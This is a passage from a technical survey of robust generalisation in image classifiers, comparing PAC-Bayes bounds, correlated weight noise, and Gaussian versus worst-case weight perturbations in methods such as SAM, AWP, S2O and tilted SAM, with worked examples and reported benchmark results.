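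The robust bound differs from the ordinary one only in its definition of the margin and in using B + ε instead of B. For L-infinity attacks, B is the largest pixel value, and both bounds gain the same factor for the input dimension. With pixel values up to 1 and ε = 8/255, the attack increases the main part of the penalty by only about 3% for the same weights and threshold. The theorem also extends to attacks outside these norm balls, with B + ε replaced by the greatest length of an attacked input. It extends to a simple kind of residual network as well, with ‖W_l‖₂ replaced by ‖W_l‖₂ + 1.

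Robust generalisation gaps are much larger than ordinary ones, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the weights and margins that adversarial training produces. They trained VGG-19 networks, a standard convolutional design, with and without attacks:

| Measurement | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generalisation gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
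| Ordinary bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust generalisation gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The robust bound is larger than the ordinary one on every dataset, as their explanation predicts, but the bound doesn't grow in proportion to the generalisation gap. On MNIST the gap grows almost ninefold and the bound only 2.4-fold, while on CIFAR-100 the gap grows about threefold and the bound almost fiftyfold. Spectral complexity may contribute to the robust generalisation gap, but these results don't show that it accounts for most of it.

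### Correlated noise and S2O

All these bounds use independent noise in each weight. The theory behind S2O, the penalty on correlations between weights, lets the noise be correlated within each layer. In 2022, *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* added these correlations to the bound of Farnia and colleagues. In 2026, Jin and colleagues used the bound of Xiao and colleagues instead, so they no longer needed assumptions about the attack.

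Let the noise in layer l have covariance σ²R_l, where R_l is a correlation matrix with ones on its diagonal. With the prior N(0, σ²I), the KL divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12\sum_l\ln\det R_l.$$

The determinant is 1 for independent noise and smaller for correlated noise, so correlations increase the penalty. Two weights with a correlation of 0.9, for example, add 0.83 to the KL divergence. Correlations can also increase the spectral norm of the noise, because changes in different weights reinforce each other. The proof must then use a smaller σ, which increases the penalty again. Jin and colleagues conclude that training should reduce the correlations.

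This inference has a problem. For given weights w, both correlation terms are smallest when the noise is independent. PAC-Bayes allows any choice of posterior, so a developer can always choose independent noise, whatever correlations the trained network appears to have. Allowing correlations therefore doesn't improve the best available bound in this family, and reducing them doesn't by itself strengthen the guarantee. The penalty could still help training for other reasons.

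S2O estimates the covariance of the weights from the inverse of the Hessian. It approximates the Hessian as a product of two factors, one that depends on the features entering the layer and one that depends on the curvature of the loss in the layer's outputs. S2O keeps only the feature factor, inverts it, rescales the inverse's diagonal to ones, and penalises the sum of the squared entries. The training objective includes this penalty for both clean and attacked images. To save computation, Jin and colleagues apply it only to the last layer, so S2O mainly discourages correlations between the features entering that layer.

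The first tests of S2O combined it with ordinary adversarial training on a PreAct ResNet-18. Against 20-step PGD, robust accuracy rose from 52.77% to 55.11% on CIFAR-10, from 28.02% to 30.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.91% to 64.83% on SVHN. Clean accuracy also rose on all three datasets. Training on CIFAR-10 took 19% longer per epoch.

The gains are less consistent under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.3% with a penalty strength of 0.1, the setting used for the PGD result. With a strength of 0.3, the default in most of the other experiments, accuracy fell to 46.5% under AutoAttack but stayed above the baseline under PGD. The stronger penalty also reduced the robust generalisation gap from 9.56 to 5.12 percentage points, but two-thirds of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the training set.

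Jin and colleagues also combined S2O with TRADES and AWP. The results under AutoAttack were:

| Dataset and network | TRADES | TRADES and S2O | TRADES and AWP | TRADES, AWP and S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

AWP helped more than S2O in every row. Adding S2O to AWP helped in two rows and slightly reduced accuracy in the other. The ranking may depend on the setting, since S2O outperformed AWP in the ImageNet experiments of Wang, Ding and colleagues.

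The improvements were small with synthetic images. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned existing WideResNet-28-10 networks with S2O for five epochs, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.0% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose more for vision transformers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by 2.2 points for one network and 3.4 for another. The tables give a single figure for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

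### Less noise in sensitive directions

Correlations are more useful if the noise can also differ in size between directions. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, optimise the whole covariance matrix. Their results cover ordinary loss, without an attacker.

They start with a sensitivity matrix A that limits how much noise can change any output:

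$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_\infty \le \|Au\| \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

The margin lemma then applies if ‖Au‖ is below θ/4 in at least half of the noise draws. With noise covariance σ²R, this holds when 1/σ² is about 65 tr(ARAᵀ)/θ². Substituting this value into the KL divergence and dropping constants leaves an expression to minimise over R:

$$\frac{65\|w\|^2}{\theta^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(ARA^\top)+\mathrm{tr}(R)-\ln\det R.$$

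Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$R^* = \left(I+\frac{65\|w\|^2}{\theta^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1}.$$

The best noise is therefore smaller in directions that affect the outputs more. The proof behind the trace penalty used noise variances of the same form, with the curvature of the loss in place of output sensitivity. Training methods can do something similar by using past gradients to shape the noise.

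How much this improves the bound depends on A. The simplest choice of A treats all directions within a layer as equally sensitive and works for any feed-forward ReLU network. It replaces the factor h ln(Lh) in the ordinary bound with h². This removes a logarithm that grows with depth, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is worse for wide networks. With ten layers of 512 units, the main part of the penalty would be nearly eight times as large as in the ordinary bound, ignoring differences in the constants.

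Other choices of A give much smaller bounds but require more structure. If only K directions in each layer affect the outputs, where K is the number of classes, the factor becomes K. For the same network with ten classes, this would make the penalty about 21 times smaller. To first order, each input has at most K sensitive directions per layer, but these usually differ between inputs, and a single A has to work for every input. Yi and colleagues state that a network without the required structure needs the looser bound that treats all directions equally.

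Their bounds for convolutional networks use norms of the filters instead of norms of the full weight matrices. This avoids counting the same weights repeatedly, since the same small filter acts at many positions in an image.

Yi and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a possible extension, and the argument of Xiao and colleagues appears to provide it. If the bound ‖Au‖ also holds for every attacked input, the worst-case difference between two scores changes by at most 2‖Au‖. This is below θ/2 in at least half of the draws, as the robust margin lemma requires. Replacing B with B + ε in A would be enough for the version that treats all directions in a layer equally.

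## How far the Gaussian average lies from the worst case

How well Gaussian noise can replace a worst-case search depends mainly on how much the loss's curvature varies between directions. The simplest case is a quadratic loss at a stationary point, where a perturbation v raises the loss by ½vᵀHv, with H the Hessian.

### Equal lengths on a quadratic loss

The worst perturbation of length r points entirely along the direction of greatest curvature. Gaussian noise spreads its length over all d directions, and its expected squared length is dσ². Setting r² = dσ² makes the two perturbations equally long, and they then raise the loss by

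$$\text{worst case: } \frac{r^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}, \qquad \text{average: } \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d}.$$

The fraction tr(H)/d is the mean eigenvalue of H. For perturbations of equal length, the ratio of the worst case to the average is therefore the top eigenvalue divided by the mean eigenvalue.

If no curvature is negative, the worst perturbation of a given length raises the loss between 1 and d times as much as Gaussian noise of the same length does on average, where d is the number of weights. The ratio is 1 when all curvatures are equal and d when the loss curves in only one direction. Both rises grow with the square of the length, so the noise has to be longer by the square root of the ratio to raise the loss as much as the worst perturbation does. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, this factor could be anywhere from 1 to about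 3,300.

Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and its loss has one curvature of 100 and 9,999 curvatures of 0.01. With r = 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss by ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5. Gaussian noise of the same length has σ = 0.001. The trace is about 200, so the noise raises the loss by ½ × 0.001² × 200 = 0.0001 on average. The worst-case increase is 5,000 times larger, and the noise would have to be about 71 times longer to match it.

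Drawing the noise many times and keeping the worst draw would not help. Noise of length 0.1 would need a component of about 0.07 along the steep direction to produce even half the worst-case rise. Its standard deviation in that direction is 0.001, so the probability of such a draw is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Making the noise 71 times longer makes the average rise in loss equal to the worst-case rise, but only half of that average comes from the steep direction. The other half comes from the 9,999 flat directions, which contribute nothing to the worst case. Training with this noise would put as much emphasis on the flat directions combined as on the steep one.

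Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use this comparison to justify minimising the top eigenvalue. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise and replace the trace with its largest possible value:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H) \le \frac{d\sigma^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}.$$

The inequality is correct, but in the worked example it replaces a trace of 200 with an upper bound of 1,000,000. The paper's bound also has an error term that grows with the cube of the number of weights. The bound therefore gives only weak support for minimising the top eigenvalue.

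### When noise is a poor approximation

Changing the example shows what makes the approximation better or worse. The noise and the worst-case perturbation have equal length in every row:

| Version of the example | Worst-case rise | Average rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steep direction, r = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| The flat directions have curvature −0.01 instead of 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 100 million |
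| The loss also has a slope of 1 along a flat direction, and r = 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
| The noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| All curvatures equal 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Gaussian average approximates the worst case poorly in the original example because one direction is sharp and many are flat. The effective number of steep directions, k = tr(H)/λ_max, is the number of directions with curvature λ_max that would give the same trace. The ratio of worst case to average is d/k. In the example, k is 2, and adding flat directions would increase the ratio.

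The ratio can exceed d when some curvatures are negative, because positive and negative curvatures cancel in the trace. Noise may then leave the average loss unchanged, or even lower it, at weights where a worst-case perturbation would raise the loss sharply. A smooth loss has no negative curvature at an exact minimum, but training usually stops before reaching one.

A nonzero gradient g also increases the ratio, because it adds about r‖g‖ to the worst-case rise and nothing to the average. This term is proportional to r, while the curvature term is proportional to r², so the ratio grows as both perturbations get shorter. This matters for AWP because its perturbations are short and it computes them from batches, whose gradients are rarely zero even when the gradient over the whole training set is zero.

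An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that the slope matters in ordinary training too. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reversed version of SAM, which perturbs the weights downhill instead of uphill. Reversing v doesn't change ½vᵀHv, so the two versions should perform similarly if this term explains SAM's benefit. On clean test images, SAM reached 95.5% accuracy, ordinary training 94.8% and the reversed version 94.4%. But the slope does not seem to explain the whole benefit either, because training with an explicit penalty of r‖g‖ reached only 95.0%.

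Long noise causes a different problem, because the loss may not stay quadratic that far from the minimum. Suppose the loss in the worked example also contains the fourth power of each weight's distance from the minimum. These terms add only 0.0001 to the worst-case rise at r = 0.1. When the noise is 71 times longer, they add 3σ⁴ per weight on average, or 0.75 in total, more than the 0.5 from the curvature. Training with this noise would mostly reduce fourth-order terms that hardly affect the worst case. In other networks the loss may level off instead, and the quadratic model would overestimate the effect of long noise.

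### When noise is a good approximation

Noise works best when all 10,000 curvatures are equal. Steps of the same size then raise the loss equally in every direction, so searching for a worse direction gains nothing. A single draw is also enough to estimate the average, because the rise in loss varies by only about 1.4% from one draw to the next.

Restricting the noise to a few directions also limits the ratio. If the noise acts in only ten directions, none with negative curvature, the worst perturbation within those directions raises the loss at most ten times as much as the average. This comparison is informative about the whole network only if the ten directions include the steepest ones.

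A third possibility is to align the noise with the curvature. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the average rise is ½tr(HΣ), and the expected squared length is tr(Σ). Making the variance in each direction proportional to the curvature brings the average to half the worst case in the example. Putting all the variance along the steep direction makes the average equal to the worst case, but the noise then varies only along that direction.

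Finding the steep direction can take little computation. Luo and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian, which stretches the vector most along the top eigenvector. They use five multiplications every 100 training steps. Each takes one to two times as long as a gradient computation, so on average this adds at most a tenth of a gradient computation per step.

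Aligned noise, however, conflicts with the PAC-Bayes bound. When the noise variance can differ between directions, the bound is tightest with the least noise in the steepest directions. Aligned noise approximates the worst case by being largest in those directions, so it raises the bound's data term as much as possible for its length. A developer who uses it is therefore approximating AWP's objective rather than minimising the bound over the choice of posterior.

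### Measurements on trained networks

In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li and colleagues (2024) compared random and worst-case weight perturbations of different sizes on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks. Random noise needed a norm roughly 100 times that of the worst-case perturbations to raise the average loss over the whole training set by a similar amount. They appear to have computed the worst-case perturbations separately for batches of 256 images, which probably makes this ratio somewhat larger.

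The gap is similar for the robust loss. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang perturbed the weights of an adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 and attacked the images again after each perturbation. Noise clearly raised the robust loss only at a relative size of 1, where its norm equalled that of the weights. A worst-case perturbation raised the loss substantially at a relative size of 0.005. These sizes differ by a factor of 200, although the experiment did not match the two increases in loss exactly.

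They found a similar factor when they used noise during adversarial training. The noise flattened the robust loss surface only at relative sizes of 0.6 or more, and needed a relative size of 1 to make the surface about as flat as AWP did at 0.005. The limits that Stutz and colleagues set on random and worst-case perturbations differ by a larger factor, about 670.

In the quadratic model, if noise must be 100 times longer than a worst-case perturbation to do the same damage, the ratio of worst case to average is about 10,000, and a network with 11 million weights has about 1,100 effective steep directions. A factor of 200 gives about 275. Both are tiny fractions of the number of weights, so the curvature of these networks seems to be very uneven, even more so than in the worked example. These estimates are rough because they ignore the slope, which also makes worst-case perturbations more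 damaging, and because a quadratic model is unlikely to hold for noise as long as the weights. In high dimensions such noise is almost perpendicular to the weights, so adding it turns each layer's weight vector by about 45 degrees.

The true worst case may be further from the average than these experiments suggest. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains that SAM's maximum is usually approximated with one or a few steps of gradient ascent, which can miss the direction that raises the loss most. If the loss in the worked example also has a slope of 1 along a flat direction, a gradient step of length 0.1 from the original loss's stationary point raises the loss by 0.1, while the worst-case perturbation of that length raises it by 0.505.

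When Luo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SAM's perturbations were poorly aligned with the top eigenvector, and SAM didn't reduce the top eigenvalue efficiently. Adding part of the estimated eigenvector to the perturbation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 77.4% to 78.3%, and the trained network had a smaller top eigenvalue and a smaller trace than with SAM alone. So worst-case and average sharpness can fall together, even though the theory allows them to move in opposite directions.

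Longer noise also makes training harder. Li, Tao and colleagues derive a bound on the size of the gradient during training with noise, and one term in the bound doesn't shrink as training continues. That term is proportional to the squared length of the noise, so making the noise 100 times longer multiplies it by 10,000.

### A theorem that connects the average to the maximum

Although the average and the maximum can be far apart, there is a mathematical connection between them. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, show that replacing the average loss with a particular upper bound leads to a maximum like SAM's. They start from the Bayesian problem of choosing a distribution Q over the weights to minimise

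$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),$$

which has the same form as the linear PAC-Bayes bound. They use the ordinary training loss L̂, but the derivation treats it only as a function of the weights, so the robust loss R̂ could take its place.

The derivation is easiest to follow for a network with one weight. A Gaussian distribution over this weight is determined by two numbers, a = E[w] and b = E[w²]. Let f(a, b) = −E[L̂(w)] be the expected negative loss. The surface f need not be convex, but we can approximate it from below with flat planes. Among planes with slopes p and q, the highest one that never rises above f is pa + qb − f*(p, q), where

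$$f^*(p,q) = \sup_{a,b}\,\big[pa+qb-f(a,b)\big].$$

This function f* is the Fenchel conjugate of f. At each point (a, b), the highest of these planes gives the value of the biconjugate f**. The biconjugate is the largest convex function that never exceeds f, so −f** is an upper bound on the average loss.

The maximum over weights appears when we calculate f*. Since a and b are themselves averages, the expression in brackets is the average of pw + qw² + L̂(w) over the Gaussian. An average can't exceed the maximum, but a Gaussian centred on the maximising weight comes arbitrarily close to it as its variance shrinks to zero. The highest average over all Gaussians is therefore the highest value at any single weight:

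$$f^*(p,q) = \sup_w\,\big[pw+qw^2+\hat L(w)\big].$$

Now write the slopes as p = w₀/σ² and q = −1/(2σ²), and let v = w − w₀. Completing the square gives

$$f^*(p,q) = \sup_v\Big[\hat L(w_0+v)-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac{w_0^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the loss under the worst perturbation of w₀, with a penalty on the perturbation's length instead of a fixed limit.

The last step replaces the average loss in the Bayesian problem with −f** and minimises over Q, which has an exact solution. For a network with any number of weights, a prior with standard deviation σ_P and a fixed σ, the remaining objective is

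$$\sup_v\Big[\hat L(w_0+v)-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac{\|w_0\|^2}{2(\sigma^2+\sigma_P^2)}$$

plus a constant. The second term is ordinary weight decay. Möllenhoff and Khan conclude that, for every radius and weight decay in SAM, some values of σ and weight decay give this relaxed objective the same minimiser as SAM.

### Conditions of the theorem

Calculating f* requires the loss to be continuous, bounded below and no larger than some quadratic function of the weights. The last condition is doubtful for deep networks. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by 1,024, so the cross-entropy can grow much faster than a quadratic. Möllenhoff and Khan suggest restricting the maximum to a neighbourhood of the current weights in such cases. They also assume that the loss tends to infinity as the weights do, which ensures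 that f* is finite only when q is negative.

Replacing a length penalty with SAM's fixed limit requires the worst perturbation to have the full length r. This condition fails if the loss has a local maximum inside the ball, but Möllenhoff and Khan consider such a maximum unlikely because training has already moved the weights towards a flat minimum.

Their proof matches stationary points, where the gradients with respect to the weights and the perturbation both vanish. This is weaker than proving that the two objectives have the same global minimisers. At a stationary point, the penalty and the fixed limit lead to the same perturbation if

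$$\sigma^2 = \frac{r}{\|\nabla \hat L(w+v)\|}.$$

The required σ therefore depends on the gradient at the solution, and two different solutions of SAM may need different values.

This formula does not make the two perturbations equally long, although Möllenhoff and Khan describe r and σ as playing the same role. In the worked example, the gradient at the worst perturbation is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so σ is √(0.1/10) = 0.1. Gaussian noise with this σ is 100 times as long as r. Halving r also halves the gradient, so σ does not change.

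### Why the original objectives still differ

The theorem relates SAM to the relaxed objective, not to the average loss under noise. The relaxed objective is an upper bound on that average and equals it in the limit of zero variance. At larger variances the two can differ, so minimising the relaxed objective need not minimise the average loss.

The derivation also requires Gaussians whose variance can shrink to zero. Training with weight noise keeps σ fixed, and Möllenhoff and Khan note that their proof doesn't work for a Gaussian with fixed covariance. With σ fixed, the highest average is the maximum of the noise-smoothed loss, which can be much lower than the maximum of the original loss.

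The original objectives can also rank minima differently. In the earlier example, one minimum has curvatures of 8 and 2 and the other has curvatures of 6 and 6. The SAM objective is lower at the second for any small radius, while the noise objective is lower at the first for any small σ, so no choice of small σ makes the rankings match.

Möllenhoff and Khan tested the size of the gap on a logistic regression with two weights and found that f and f** gave very similar distributions over the weights. But with two weights and no negative curvature, the worst case at a minimum of the loss is at most twice the average, so this result is not strong evidence about large networks. Li, Tao and colleagues also point to gaps between the original objectives and the relaxation when explaining why noise has performed worse than worst-case perturbations in practice.

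### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose an objective that gradually changes from the average to the maximum:

$$L_t(w) = \frac1t\ln\mathbb{E}_v\big[e^{t\hat L(w+v)}\big].$$

In their experiments, v comes from a ball of radius r, and the tilt t controls how strongly the objective emphasises high losses. L_t approaches the average loss over the ball as t approaches zero, and the maximum loss over the ball as t tends to infinity. With Gaussian noise in place of the ball, the latter limit would be the maximum loss over all possible weights, because the noise has no maximum length.

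For small t, the objective is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance:

$$L_t(w) \approx \mathbb{E}_v[\hat L(w+v)]+\frac t2\mathrm{Var}_v[\hat L(w+v)].$$

The variance of the loss under Gaussian weight noise reflects effects that the average does not. The slope contributes σ²‖g‖² to the variance, and curvature contributes ½σ⁴tr(H²). Positive and negative curvatures cannot cancel in the curvature term because tr(H²) sums their squares.

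The gradient of L_t is an average of the gradients at the perturbed weights w+v, each counted in proportion to e^{tL̂(w+v)}. All perturbations count equally at t = 0, and only the worst ones matter at large t. Li, Zhou and Bilmes show that the limit on how quickly this gradient can change grows in proportion to t, which makes the objective harder to optimise. They also prove, for a class of losses that includes generalised linear models, that a larger t more strongly favours flatter solutions, meaning those whose loss varies less under perturbation.

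Their generalisation bound suggests that an intermediate t works best. But the bound has no penalty for using the training data to choose the weights, so it can hold only for weights fixed in advance.

In high dimensions, t has to be very large before the objective differs much from the average. On a quadratic loss at a minimum, the change begins at around

$$t \approx \frac{d}{r^2\lambda_{\max}},$$

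because steep perturbations are so rare that they need an enormous weight to affect the result. This threshold is 10,000 in the worked example. At t = 100, the objective is only about 0.25% higher than the average, and at t = 100,000 it has reached about two-thirds of the worst-case rise.

Li, Zhou and Bilmes tried values of t up to 100. By the quadratic formula, the threshold for t in their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 is about 800,000, even at the largest radius they tested, 0.2. The benefits they observed therefore probably depend on how they sample the perturbations. Their algorithm starts from several random points near the current weights, takes a gradient ascent step of length r from each, and then gives more weight to the results with higher losses. This amounts to running several worst-case searches. They acknowledge that it doesn't estimate the tilted objective consistently. Sampling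 perturbations at random without the ascent step gave lower accuracy, even with many more samples.

This algorithm found flatter solutions than SAM in ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the top Hessian eigenvalue was 342 after ordinary training, 233 after SAM and 141 after tilted training with t = 20. The next four eigenvalues were also less than half their values after ordinary training. Tilted training also gave a lower average loss under Gaussian noise than SAM did.

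Tilted training reached 77.8% test accuracy, compared with 76.5% for SAM, but most of this gain came from extra computation, since SAM reached 77.4% when it ran for the same length of time. With three to five samples per update, the tilted algorithm needs six to ten gradient computations, compared with SAM's two, so it loses the main advantage of random noise.

Möllenhoff and Khan combine noise and search with less computation. Their algorithm, bSAM, draws one Gaussian noise vector, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and uses that gradient to choose a worst-case perturbation of the original weights. It also learns a separate noise variance for each weight and makes larger perturbations where the variance is larger. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, bSAM reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for SAM, and removing the Gaussian noise consistently made the results worse. Neither the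 bSAM nor the tilted-training experiments included attacks on the inputs, so they don't show whether combining noise and search would improve robust accuracy.

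## Training results when noise replaces the search

### The direct test in adversarial training

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang) compares random weight noise with AWP by adversarially training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, at relative perturbation sizes from 0.0001 to 2. Random noise of relative size up to 0.3 barely improved robust accuracy on test images, and noise of 0.6 or more reduced it. AWP helped at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01, and raised the best robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%.

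Noise flattened the robust loss surface only at sizes of 0.6 or more, so training with less noise was nearly the same as training without it. At every tested size that flattened the surface, robust accuracy on the training images fell sharply, and accuracy on the test images fell with it.

The test covers one network and one dataset, and Wu, Xia and Wang don't report trying refinements that later made noise more effective in ordinary training, such as increasing it gradually. But their AWP result has held up fairly well. With the same network and dataset, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 56.27% accuracy against 20-step PGD for its training method, less than one percentage point above AWP's 2020 score.

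### Randomised adversarial training by Taylor expansion

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, report that Gaussian weight noise improves robust accuracy. This seems to contradict the result above, but their method uses very little actual noise.

They start from TRADES and average its penalty, which compares the outputs for a clean image x and its attacked version x′, over weight noise u:

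$$\ell(f_w(x),y) + 6\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\ell\big(f_{w+u}(x),\,f_{w+u}(x')\big)\big].$$

For each batch, the algorithm draws one noise vector with σ = 0.01 and attacks the noisy network. It does not compute the training gradient at w + u, as ordinary noise training would. Instead it expands the network's output in the noise:

$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + J_x u + \tfrac12 u^\top H_x u,$$

where J_x and H_x contain the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. It then replaces the averaged penalty with three separate ones, which compare the outputs, the first derivatives and the second derivatives for the two images.

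A squared difference shows what the first-derivative penalty does. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\|J_xu-J_{x'}u\|^2 = \sigma^2\|J_x-J_{x'}\|^2,$$

which contains no random numbers. The penalty pushes the network towards weights that affect its output in the same way on clean and attacked images. Its strength is a separate setting that doesn't depend on σ. In this respect the method resembles S2O, which Jin and colleagues also derive from weight noise but apply as a penalty.

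Local convexity of the loss, the reason Jin and colleagues give, doesn't by itself guarantee that their three separate penalties add up to an upper bound on the original one. The squared difference is convex, for example, but splitting a difference of 2 into two differences of 1 lowers the total from 4 to 2. The method may still work, but its objective isn't necessarily an upper bound on the noise objective.

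They compared TRADES with and without the Taylor penalties, and with and without AWP. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Dataset and network | TRADES | TRADES and Taylor penalties | TRADES and AWP | TRADES, AWP and Taylor penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.0% | 54.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 44.3% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
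| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |

The penalties work better as an addition to AWP's worst-case search than as a replacement for it. They improved every baseline and also raised clean accuracy, by more than four points for the CIFAR-100 network with AWP. When they replaced AWP, they did worse than it in three of the four rows and about equally well in the fourth.

Some of the gains may be smaller than they look. When Jin and colleagues changed the strength of the penalties on a PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 50.3% with no clear pattern. That variation is larger than the spread they report between repeated runs, which is under 0.4 points. They also chose the strength based on accuracies on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in three of the rows above.

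On the WideResNet-34-10, the first-derivative penalty lengthened each epoch by 30%, and both penalties together lengthened it by 42% and doubled memory use, whereas AWP's search adds about 8% to training time. Because the baselines use neither the noisy attack nor the penalties, the experiments don't isolate the effect of noise.

### Why large noise harms training

A convergence theorem from Li and colleagues offers one explanation for the damage. It concerns ordinary training in which each step uses the gradient at w + u. Suppose that the gradient of the training loss L̂ changes by at most β times the distance moved. (This β has nothing to do with the constant in the linear PAC-Bayes bound.) Let M limit the variance of the batch gradients, and let the learning rate shrink as η₀/√t. After T steps, the average squared length of the gradient satisfies

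$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L(w_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2(\hat L(w_0)-\hat L^*)}{\eta_0\sqrt T} + (2\beta M+\beta^3\sigma^2d)\,\eta_0\frac{\ln T}{\sqrt T} + 2\beta^2\sigma^2d,$$

where L̂* is the lowest possible loss.

The first two terms shrink towards zero as training continues, but the last leaves an error floor because the algorithm follows the gradient at w + u rather than the gradient at w. The two gradients differ by at most β‖u‖, and the square of this difference averages at most β²σ²d. Once the gradient at w is shorter than the difference, the noise could determine the direction of the step, so the proof can no longer guarantee progress.

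The floor grows with the squared length of the noise, σ²d, so it is very high for noise long enough to match the effect of a worst-case perturbation. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so it doesn't prove that training stops at the floor. On a quadratic loss, the errors in the noisy gradient average to zero, so training can still reach the minimum if the learning rate shrinks. Noise training also minimises the average loss around w, and the lowest point of that average may not be a minimum of L̂, so a gradient that stays above zero isn't always a failure. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, but the robust loss has kinks.

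Long noise can do more direct damage by erasing a minimum from the averaged loss. Take a loss with a single basin of width s:

$$\hat L(w) = 1-e^{-\|w\|^2/(2s^2)}.$$

It is 0 at the bottom and close to 1 far away. Gaussian noise raises the average loss at the bottom to

$$1-\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big)^{-d/2}.$$

With 10,000 weights and σ = s/1,000, the noise vector has length 0.1s, and the average loss at the bottom is only 0.005. With σ = s/10, the noise in each weight is still much smaller than the basin, but the whole vector has length 10s. The average loss at the bottom is then within 10⁻²¹ of 1, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

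Larger noise has a benefit in theory. Li and colleagues cite a result that averaging the loss over noise makes it smoother, meaning that its gradient changes more slowly. If α is the steepest slope of the original loss, the proven limit on how fast the gradient can change falls from β to α/σ, but only once σ exceeds α/β. Developers therefore need noise large enough to smooth the loss but small enough to train with, and no noise level in the robust training experiment did both.

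### Repairs to noise training

Li and colleagues tried to make larger noise usable in ordinary training. Their main repair mixes the noisy loss with the loss at the unperturbed weights:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u[\hat L(w+u)] + (1-\lambda)\,\hat L(w).$$

The experiments use λ = 0.5, so each update averages a noisy gradient and a noise-free one. The noise-free gradient keeps information about the loss at the current weights w that large noise would obscure.

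Mixing multiplies the error floor by λ², so with λ = 0.5 the noise can be twice as long for the same floor. By the trace expansion, the mixed loss with noise σ/λ penalises curvature with the term

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{(\sigma/\lambda)^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

which is twice the penalty from plain noise. In practice they increased σ by less than this, from 0.01 to 0.015 on the CIFAR datasets and from 0.003 to 0.005 on ImageNet.

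All their noise methods also scale the noise by filter, a technique from earlier work. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. Each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of σ times the norm of its filter, so rescaling a filter also rescales its noise. They increase σ gradually over training to avoid the largest noise while the network is still far from a good solution.

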